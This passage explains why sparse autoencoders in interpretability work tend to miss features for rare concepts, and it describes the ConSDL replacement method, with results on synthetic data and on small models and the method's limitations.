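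Given these results, an auditor who trusts only features that recur across runs would discard features for rare concepts more often than others. Pooling several runs would find more features for rare concepts. If each run had a 30% chance of learning a feature for a given concept, at least one of five independent runs would do so 83% of the time. A feature that appears in only one run may still be an accident of training, so the auditor would have to check it another way, for example by testing it on new text or steering with it.

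### Replacing the encoder

The SAE's encoder causes some of these failures, because it has to choose the active features and their strengths in a single step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced it with a method called ConSDL, which finds the best strengths for each activation separately by minimising

½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

where the columns of W are the feature directions and a lists their strengths, none of them negative. It then re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the λ term, which makes them too small. While learning the directions, it also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

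Tests of ConSDL on artificial data used 3,072 to 12,288 known directions and varied how unequal their frequencies were. ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while existing SAEs became much less accurate as the number of directions grew and the frequencies became more unequal. This suggests that SAEs miss some rare concepts because of how they are trained, and that a better method could recover them from the same activations.

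However, the strengths in this data came from the same distribution for common and rare directions, so the test covers rare concepts that are well represented. It doesn't show what happens when rarity weakens the representation. ConSDL is also still limited by dictionary size. Its loss rewards a feature according to how often that feature is useful, so a dictionary that is too small would still favour common concepts.

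ConSDL's feature directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six existing types of SAE, when tested on activations from two small language models and two image models. Its features were not clearly better at detecting particular concepts. In 113 yes-or-no language tasks, the single best ConSDL feature had an average AUROC of 0.73 in Pythia-160M and 0.74 in GPT-2 Small, while the best existing SAEs reached 0.73 and 0.75.

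Choi and colleagues did not test whether ConSDL finds more rare concepts in real models. Repeating Templeton and colleagues' count of elements, cities, animals and foods with ConSDL would be a suitable test. Training a linear probe for each name that lacks its own feature would then show how many of the missing concepts the model represents linearly.
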